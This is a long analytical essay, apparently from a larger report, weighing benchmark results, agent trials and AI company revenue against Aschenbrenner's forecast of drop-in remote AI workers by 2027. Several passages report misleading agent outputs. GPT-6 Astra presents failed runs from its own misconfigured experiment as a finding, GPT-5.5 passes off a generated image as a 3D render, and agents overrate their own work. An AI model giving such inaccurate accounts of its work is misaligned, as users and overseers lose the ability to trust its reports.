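| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 7.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 8.1 |

METR's series goes back to GPT-2, which allows a comparison of the two jumps. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. The horizon doubled roughly seven times in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Three years after GPT-4, Mythos Preview was at least eight doublings above it. By this measure, the second jump had matched the first by the spring of 2026, well before Aschenbrenner's deadline. The comparison is loose, because tasks that take a person a few seconds test something quite different from software projects, and a doubling from two seconds to four may be a smaller achievement than one from eight hours to 16.

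The doubling time depends on where the series starts. METR (2026) put it at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The shorter figures fit the acceleration in the ECI, and Epoch AI finds that METR's horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it noted that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, that gives a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. The match is less impressive because the ECI's benchmarks include METR's horizons, along with several other tests described here.

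The January figures came from a larger set of tasks, which METR calls Time Horizon 1.1. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so the change of tasks moved the measured rate of progress by about a fifth. The trend is more reliable than any single model's estimate, though both depend on which tasks METR includes. In March METR also corrected its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20% and took Opus 4.5's from 5.3 hours to 4.9.

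At the end of the series, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, from 4.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. Although Opus 4.6 could sometimes finish much longer tasks, it was only a little better at finishing short ones reliably, so a company that wanted to delegate work without reviewing it would have noticed a modest improvement.

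### Why the highest values are unreliable

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The estimate depends on the tasks near the length at which a model's success rate drops to one half. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and small changes in the fitted curve move the estimate a lot. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and for Mythos Preview METR could give only a minimum. Saturated benchmarks have the same problem, but it shows up there as scores near 100% instead of a very wide interval.

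Longer tasks are hard to add because someone has to write them and make sure that a program or a person can mark the result. Paying a skilled worker to spend two weeks on a task also costs a lot more than paying for an hour. Few people are willing to spend months on a test, and the models have changed by the time they finish.

METR has not extended the series since. When Metavert read the data on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not regard the result as robust. According to Hindustan Times, it was also among the outside organisations that tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November. No public horizon appears to exist for that model or for GPT-6 Astra, and METR says it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. The steep part of the curve therefore ends in the spring of 2026 and can't show whether progress sped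 up or slowed down after that. Forecasters who extend it to the end of 2027 are starting from a lower bound.

### Programs rebuilt from nothing

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026, tests much longer work. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, biology tools, and cryptography and compression software. A solution counts as correct only if its output matches the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees. The main ranking uses the 15 medium and large programs. Agents must rebuild each one in two programming languages, and Epoch AI runs each of the 30 tasks three times.

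Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251 in computing. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. That is far beyond the 12-hour horizon of the model's predecessor, Opus 4.6.

This does not contradict METR's measurements. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives about a 24% chance of success on an 80-hour task and 8% on a 680-hour task, so an occasional success at that length is unsurprising. Rebuilding a program also suits an agent unusually well because the original's behaviour shows exactly what the new program should do, whereas an engineer building a new product has to decide that. The agent can keep comparing outputs and fixing the differences until its budget runs out.

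Agents may have failed some earlier long tasks only because they ran out of budget. Most coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks, according to The Decoder. MirrorCode allows far more, and a single run on one of its largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

Opus 4.7 led the ranking at launch with 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted in his newsletter an estimate by Epoch AI and METR that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, succeeding only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. That gain is substantial but slower than the rise on FrontierMath.

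The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen some of the original code in pretraining. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they did not seem to have memorised and failed on others they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes, though it may have helped with some.

### When length matters less

METR's curve relies on longer tasks being harder in a regular way. That holds for its software tasks but may not hold for other work. A 2026 study of thousands of job tasks found that AI models' success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer. One likely reason is that some tasks take people a long time because they involve a lot of text, which a model can read and write much faster.

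The time horizon is a poor summary of progress when the curve of success rate against task length is flat. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 60%. If its curve were as steep as Opus 4.6's, its horizon would double. If the curve were a quarter as steep, the same improvement would multiply the horizon by about 15, for example from one day's work to three weeks', although the model had become only slightly more dependable.

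In such work, models improve gradually at short and long tasks alike. A model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of every length still fails four in ten of those that take a few minutes, so a long horizon would not make it dependable. It could still save a lot of time if a person can spot its failures quickly, but none of the measures above shows how often that is possible.

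## Whether agents can do a remote worker's job

An agent that can spend 19 days rebuilding a program can clearly work long enough for a large project. But an employee also has to learn how the company works, use its software and notice when work is wrong. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier. GPT-4 had read none of the company's documents, could work alone only briefly, and could do little except exchange text. He expected developers to fix all of this by 2027, which would turn the chatbot into a drop-in remote worker.

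### Learning on the job

Aschenbrenner thought a long context window might be enough to onboard a model, because a company could put its documents and messages in the prompt. According to Journal du Net, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both accept about 1 million tokens, which would take a person about a working week to read.

But an agent also fills the context window with its own work, and its parameters don't change while it works. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces the earlier record with a summary, called compaction. On a long job, the agent keeps only what it put into its summaries and notes, so how much it learns depends on how well it writes them.

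EBR-bench, Epoch AI's board-game test, measures this kind of learning by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a game about exploring a wilderness. Few people know the game, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision matters little. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, a model plays the opening segment ten times. The first eight games are practice, and the score is the better result from the last two, out of 21 objectives. An experienced person needs two to four hours per game, so ten games take about as long as a first week in a job.

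Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that, at the launch in July, the leading models did not improve over 30 games and scored far below an expert, who reached 20 objectives.

Later models learn something from practice. Epoch AI compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score in a separate run without practice. At the end of July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five objectives higher after practice in one set-up, and other leading models scored two to three higher. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games but dropped them because the extra practice made little difference, whereas a person may need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers.

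The software that manages a model's memory can matter as much as the practice. When Epoch AI compacted the record at 250,000 tokens instead of close to the context window's limit, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower (about 2.5 objectives) and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher (about 2.8). This counts against the idea that a long window is enough by itself.

In October Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Earlier models had played it without working out how much it could do, so Astra's discovery was an achievement. Epoch AI banned the card anyway, because it let players skip much of the planning that the test was meant to measure.

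Epoch AI now finds that leading models beat the median human player on average and occasionally match the best. The comparison group had only 13 people, who were recruited through the designers' friends and colleagues and could play for up to 60 paid hours.

Generality Labs, a company that Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It also thought the test gave models too little help to show what they could learn. Epoch AI accepted that the set-up probably understates what models can do at best, but refused to force agents to reorganise their notes, because it wanted to measure whether they would do so without being told, which an employer would also want to know.

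### Long projects

Agents have improved more at working for long periods than at learning as they work. METR's time horizon rose from minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years. But an agent has more chances on a long project to make a mistake that nobody catches, and agents judge their own work poorly.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes this problem in tests on freelance projects, where agents tended to overrate their own work. The Center therefore added a second agent as a critic. The critic opened the finished files, took screenshots, compared the work with the client's brief and sent it back for revision until the work passed or the budget ran out. This improved the results, although the first agent had the tools to make the same checks itself.

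Tests can also include outside criticism. Doubao (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company ByteDance, describes 19 office assignments in finance, education, healthcare and law that would each take an experienced professional about three full days. Many include several rounds of comments like those a client would send. This is closer to how employees finish long projects, since a manager usually sees a draft well before the deadline.

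In the Center for AI Safety's tests, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. Length also mattered little in the 2026 study of job tasks. The agents still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. If the same is true of office work, "projects lasting weeks" will vary in difficulty for agents, so agents won't become able to do them all at once.

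### Using an ordinary computer

According to Journal du Net, Fable 5.1 scored 72.9% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%. OpenAI claims Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, install software and troubleshoot problems it sees on the screen.

When a test gives partial credit, a score of 73% need not mean that an agent finished 73% of its tasks. An agent that completes 73% of the steps in every task but finishes none scores the same as one that finishes 73% of the tasks and makes no progress on the rest. An employer could give the second agent work immediately, but someone would have to find and complete the steps the first agent missed in every task. The share of tasks finished in full may be much lower than the partial-credit score, but never higher.

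Professional software is harder to use than forms and calendars. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents a Linux desktop with more than 30 applications for 3D modelling, design, video, audio and office work. An agent took a screenshot, clicked or typed, and then took another screenshot. One project was to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a picture attractive enough that a client who saw nothing else would have accepted it, but the picture came from an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced it was crude and untextured.

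The Center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI that had to open and inspect the files as a client would. The AI judge matched people's average verdict on the older models used to calibrate it. It was too generous with newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed 6.25%, but it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center blamed the judge's weak computer skills, since catching the false picture requires opening the 3D project and looking at the geometry.

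### Office assignments with everything supplied

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on the work that professionals produce. It covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals based the assignments on their own work and supplied a finished version of each, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same field compared the model's version with the professional's without knowing which was which.

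In the first results, graders judged the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2. On this evidence, models already matched experienced professionals at much of their work.

The assignments in GDPval are self-contained, however. The model receives the instructions and reference files together, writes its answer and stops. In a job, a person often has to find out which files matter, ask what the client wants and revise the work. GDPval measures the quality of the finished document, and writing it is the part of the work that suits language models best.

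OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor while writing 22% fewer tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that gain, and the company has a commercial interest in reporting it.

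Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data and tests, runs a similar benchmark in which agents use real office software to do multi-hour assignments from investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score, 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The more expensive Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, though the two scores' margins of error overlap.

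IBTimes UK also reports a measure of consistency from a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's public health insurance programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts. If every question were equally hard, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91% (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625), so an ordinary accuracy score would make the model look much more dependable than it was over repeated use.

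### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients had already paid people to do. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, product design, data analysis and web development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page puts the total at over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 a project.

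An agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good. A project that is nearly right doesn't count toward this rate, though it could earn partial credit under a rubric.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%. The table shows that rate and the later records and near-records from the Center's page. The last column gives the number of projects each rate represents.

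| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5's completion rate at 16.1%, but the Center's page gives 15.8%. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about five points either way, which is too small to cast doubt on the rise since launch.

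Some of the rise came from better test conditions. For the three newest models, the Center used stronger agent software, added the critic, and allowed up to 24 hours a project. It also set a budget of $50 a project and raised it to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. These changes are sensible if the aim is to find out what current agents can do, but readers can't tell from the table how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better support.

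The rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, a factor of more than six, in under eight months. Another rise by the same factor would take it to 100% in early 2027, but that extrapolation is unsafe because agents presumably completed the easiest projects first, and growth has to slow as the rate approaches 100%. Still, anyone who dismissed agents because of the 2.5% result would have been badly wrong about the following year, and the 15.8% result predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

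Fable 5's failures often looked good at first sight. One client wanted an engagement ring remodelled with a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but up close, the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center concluded that none of the three Fable 5 projects it displayed would pass as finished work.

The low price of each attempt is also misleading because 84% of attempts fail. If every attempt used the full $150, an accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, more than the $600 the freelancers earned on average, and someone would still have to check which attempts succeeded. The cost is lower when agents stay under the cap, and a company could use them only for the kinds of project they do well.

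In tests run within a few months of each other, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in 71% of GDPval comparisons but only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index need 3D, video or audio software and have to satisfy a client who can see small flaws.

The Remote Labor Index is still easier than a job in one important way, because each project is self-contained. The agent never has to learn a company's habits, deal with colleagues or decide which project to do first.

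### Partial credit on Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests multi-step professional assignments, and its results look very different depending on the scoring measure. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra's partial-credit score was 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

Astra was scored on all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2 on only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. If Fable 5.2 averaged around 50% on the 113, counting the other nine as complete successes or complete failures would move its average up or down by nearly four points. That would not reverse the order, but it could remove most of the lead.

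Full completion is a much harder standard than partial credit. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reported that Fable 5 passed none of the most difficult tasks, shortly after it took first place on a different leaderboard for agents. Fable 5 is two versions older than Fable 5.2, so the newest models may no longer score zero. A five-point lead in partial credit would not show whether they still do, because a model can earn those points on any tier without finishing one of the hardest tasks.

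Legal assignments can be all-or-nothing too. On a legal benchmark that OpenAI also cited in November, a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented court case, scores zero however good the rest is. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. That would be a large gain, but a law firm could not work out from the ratio alone how many submissions it would have to redo.

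### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has run the closest test of Aschenbrenner's idea, because it gave agents the regular work of an actual organisation. It began in early 2026 with Anson Ho, a senior researcher, who gave the best agents tasks he did regularly, as he described in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed every task. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

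*Can AI automate Epoch?*, published on 8 October 2026, extended the trial to six leading models and five categories of Epoch AI's work, such as graphic design and planning research. Staff graded the results by hand to the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that the organisation could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

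They consider a task with a score of 65% a failed task. Every such submission would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had handed it in. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

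In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader would have had to question the set-up to find the error, because checking the arithmetic would not have exposed it. A junior researcher could easily set the limit too low, but a colleague would expect them to look into so many empty answers before drawing a conclusion.

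Another task was to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to follow. Fable 5.1 put so much information into its chart that the message was lost, while Epoch AI's designer made a simple one. The examples followed a rule of simplicity that nobody had written down. Epoch AI came to a similar conclusion about the whole test, finding that the models handled well-defined tasks reliably and failed at the open-ended parts of the work.

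Newer models also fell short of the standard for an employee. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met that standard.

One small research organisation chose the tasks for these tests, set the standard and marked the work, so the results partly reflect its taste, especially in design. Requiring 100% is also strict, since employees regularly send each other's drafts back for changes. But a manager's judgement of a new employee depends just as much on one organisation's taste, and an agent that cannot learn that taste from examples has failed at part of the job.

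Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing mastered tasks keeps the test useful for comparing models, but it hides progress. If the models master a third of the tasks and Epoch AI replaces them with harder ones, the average can stay at 65% while the agents take over more of the staff's work.

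### Why high scores and failed projects coexist

Part of the explanation is that developers can train models for the tests. Hong and colleagues compare this to a student whose teachers prepare them for the SAT. The student's score can be genuine but still overstate how well they would do at anything else. Many tests also rank new models against old ones, so a record score doesn't necessarily show how a model compares with an employee.

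Under all-or-nothing grading, an agent can meet most of a task's requirements and still fail it, just as GPT-3 could get most digits of a sum right and still be marked wrong. If an agent had a 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, independently of the others, it would finish about 1% of its tasks. It would need a 93% chance on each requirement to finish about half.

Real requirements are not independent, which can make matters worse. An agent that nearly always meets nine of the ten but nearly always misses the last, such as judging whether an experiment makes sense, averages about 90% and finishes almost no tasks. More attempts would help little, because it usually misses the same requirement. This fits Epoch AI's results, where the models failed mostly on the open-ended parts.

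Researchers call this unevenness a jagged frontier. Employers are used to assuming that someone who can do doctoral-level physics can also keep a chart uncluttered. That is almost certainly true of a person, but it is not a safe assumption about a language model. A model's average ability can be far above a typical employee's, but whether it can handle a project unsupervised still depends on its weakest skill.

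Benchmark failures can also understate what agents can do. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* points out that an agent capable of the work may fail a benchmark because a website asked it to prove that it was human. The article recommends long, messy trials in real settings alongside benchmarks. In one, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a C compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, and it could compile the Linux kernel. Such trials involve few cases and often need human help, so they are better for showing that something is possible than for measuring how often it works.

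Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for selecting fields by their share of the economy or from a government list of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and finance. This selection is good for comparing expensive models, but a test of Aschenbrenner's forecast that nearly all remote jobs will be automated needs to include ordinary jobs too. Ability was uneven even within these fields, as Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

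### "Jagged AGI"

Some experienced users think these tests use the wrong standard. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people work with AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. He had asked the model to hack some hardware, start a profitable business, reconstruct a famously hard humanities course and do original academic research. Few employees could attempt all four. On this view, a system this broad is already generally intelligent, and its odd failures are a reason to assign its work carefully.

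Software engineers have made a stronger claim about their own field. Writers at Latent Space, a publication for people who build with AI, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used over 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. They concluded that Astra belonged to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". They know the work well, but they chose the tasks themselves, and people who receive early access tend to be enthusiasts.

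Mollick's description and Epoch AI's results can both be right, because they concern different questions. Someone who chooses the task, knows what a good answer looks like and can discard a bad one may get more from Fable 5.2 than from a colleague, but Aschenbrenner's remote worker was supposed to do the job without such a supervisor.

If agents fail because they lack a few skills, such as checking their own conclusions, one improvement could turn many 65% results into finished work within a year. The jump from 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance projects makes this plausible. If instead each field has its own unwritten standards, agents will have to master them one at a time. Hong and colleagues expect tasks to pass the threshold individually, as chart-making did, and people to hand over each task when it does. An employee's job would then shrink towards doing the tasks that agents do worst and checking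 the rest, long before any agent could do the whole job.

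## From capable models to economic use

If people hand work to agents one task at a time, the economic gains should arrive gradually, but Aschenbrenner expected them to start late and then come quickly.

### The "sonic boom"

Situational Awareness argues that models better than GPT-4 but short of a drop-in remote worker would need a great deal of "schlep", the tedious work of changing procedures and building software around a model. Its example is a firm that has to remake a whole workflow to get a 25% productivity gain from a chatbot. A drop-in remote worker would need far less schlep, because a firm could bring it in and work with it like a new colleague.

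The economic use of AI could rise abruptly if drop-in AI workers arrive before firms finish adapting to chatbots. Suppose an insurer needs three years to rebuild its claims department around a chatbot, for a gain of 25%. If the drop-in worker arrives in the second year, the insurer abandons the rebuild, which has produced almost no gain, and hands most of the department's work to the AI. If many firms do this at once, the value of AI to the economy jumps. Aschenbrenner called this a "sonic boom" and thought it plausible but not certain.

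Disappointing economic data would not count against the forecast before the drop-in worker arrives, because the argument implies that the data will disappoint until then. The argument also depends on that worker being able to do a whole job when it arrives. Epoch AI's staff found that agents could take over chart-making while still failing at research design and graphic style. If agents improve in that way, a firm has to decide for each task who checks the result and who does the remaining work, which adds more schlep.

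### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread over decades however fast the models improve. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the time people and organisations take to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged the factory floor around many small motors and retrained their workers.

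In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are costly. They cite a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

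Aschenbrenner agreed that firms have historically taken a long time to benefit from new general-purpose technologies, but he thought a drop-in AI worker would be an exception because firms would not have to reorganise to use it. However, companies already have contracts, references and managers suited to people, and they know roughly what mistakes to expect from a new employee. They would have to learn an agent's mistakes by using it, at first on work where those mistakes do little harm. Still, a capable agent could help with its own adoption by writing much of the software that connects it to a firm's systems, while electric motors could not help to redesign factories.

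The US Census Bureau tracks AI adoption by surveying about 1.2 million businesses, divided into groups that take turns answering every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By August 2025 the figure was just under 10%. The Bureau later asked about AI use in any part of the business, which gives higher figures that are not comparable with the earlier ones.

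The share of firms using AI has grown slowly compared with the sales of AI companies, but the two measure different things. The survey counts a bakery that drafted one advertisement with ChatGPT the same as a software firm that uses agents for most of its programming. Spending by existing users can therefore multiply while the share of firms using AI hardly changes.

### Whose $100 billion

Aschenbrenner estimated that a single big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, would be earning $100 billion a year from AI products and from selling access to its models by mid-2026. He is often credited with a broader forecast, of AI revenue across the industry. He called his method "very naively extrapolating". OpenAI's annual revenue rate had reportedly doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Doubling every six months would take it to about $10 billion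 by early 2025, and he assumed that a big technology company could then continue on the same path.

The extrapolated date is slightly earlier than the data imply. Growing from $2 billion to $100 billion takes 5.6 doublings, or 34 months at six months per doubling. Thirty-four months from February 2024 is December 2026, rather than mid-2026.

Anthropic's revenue is now easier to check than the other company's, because Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November. It reported a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. A run rate is recent income scaled up to a year, which Anthropic calculates from the last 28 days of usage fees and a single month of subscriptions.

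OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from people who have seen them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own outlook. The table compares both companies with a line that starts at $2 billion in February 2024 and doubles every six months.

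| End of month, 2026 | Doubling every six months | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | $57 billion | $65 billion (news report) | – |
| September | $72 billion | $71 billion (company filing) | about $50 billion (unnamed sources) |
| October | $81 billion | $81 billion (company filing) | – |
| November | $91 billion | – | $50 billion (unnamed sources) |

Anthropic's revenue matches the line only by coincidence. The line describes OpenAI's early growth. Anthropic had only $41 million of revenue in all of 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), then grew much faster than the line and met it in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has doubled about every seven months since February 2024, which is slower than the line, and after 33 months it was little more than half of what the line gives.

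Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a much higher figure for OpenAI, citing people familiar with the company's finances who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. That is hard to reconcile with the $10 billion that OpenAI took in from July to September, according to one unnamed person in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At a rate of $70 billion a year, September would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving an average of $2.1 billion for July and August, so sales would have nearly tripled within weeks. Mills's sources may have been counting signed contracts or something else that had not yet become revenue.

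*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026), a study of published accounts up to May 2026, grades AI revenue figures from A, for audited results filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, to F, for third-party estimates and companies' own classifications. Journalism with named sources gets a D. By that standard, most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's sales rests on weak evidence. Even official totals are not strictly comparable, because the companies have calculated revenue differently.

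No AI developer had a run rate of $100 billion in mid-2026, so the milestone was missed on its stated date. The big technology companies are hard to judge because part of their AI income comes from other AI companies. Microsoft's total, for instance, includes sales of server time to OpenAI, according to The Information's *AI Agenda*. The date was roughly right for the industry as a whole, since OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by August on Epoch AI's count.

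A wider count has to avoid counting the same money more than once. For example, a programmer may pay for a coding tool, whose maker pays Anthropic, which pays a cloud company. An industry report summarised in The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* counts each dollar once and gives a total of $110 billion over twelve months, with a current rate of $175 billion a year.

Readers have disagreed about how to grade his forecasts. In March 2026 a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How did Leo do* (2026), called revenue his clearest miss, when the best figure was $60 billion. Its poster had Claude do the analysis and Gemini criticise it. One commenter replied that being within a factor of two with three months to go was not bad, and the poster softened the wording. Another commenter thought Anthropic's revenue was nearer $20 billion. A forecast of exponential growth deserves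 some tolerance on dates, because at this rate a miss by a factor of two means being only six months late.

### Who is paying, and for what

Aschenbrenner illustrated the $100 billion with Microsoft Office, which had about 350 million paid subscribers. He asked whether a third of them might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year. ChatGPT now has close to that many paying customers, roughly 100 million, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). But OpenAI's revenue for the quarter, even counting everything businesses and software developers paid, comes to only $33 a month per paying customer, about a third of the price in his example.

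Anthropic grew faster by selling to businesses, especially for programming. Its revenue from July to September was nearly $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47%, a slowdown that Nolan (2026) stressed in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue doubles in about five and a half months, slightly faster than the line in the table. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the last quarter, and October's extra $10 billion is consistent with that.

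Some of this money does not come from ordinary economic use. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers.

Sales also respond quickly to model quality. OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after GPT-6.2 disappointed users, according to Hindustan Times. This weakens the view that organisations' slowness is the main limit on adoption, at least among customers who already use AI. Programming may be the easiest case for adoption, though, because developers already work entirely on computers and can test what an agent gives them. Price matters too. Anthropic made its latest Fable model cheaper as some companies cut their AI spending.

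The forecast also needs revenue to keep growing because Aschenbrenner expected the income from each generation of clusters to persuade investors to pay for the next, ten times larger. Anthropic is close to covering its running costs, with an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. About $94.3 billion of its $104 billion net loss over nine months is an accounting charge that arose because the company's own value had risen, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explains. Anthropic owes suppliers $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, mostly for computing, which is less than its current run rate.

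OpenAI is in a weaker position. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations on revenue of $10 billion, and has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue. If its sales stay flat, the company will have to borrow, raise more money or renegotiate its computing deals.

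### More code than finished software

Anthropic, which sells coding tools, told investors that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of code is weak evidence of its quality or usefulness. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, but this reflects customers' demand for Claude at least as much as employees' productivity.

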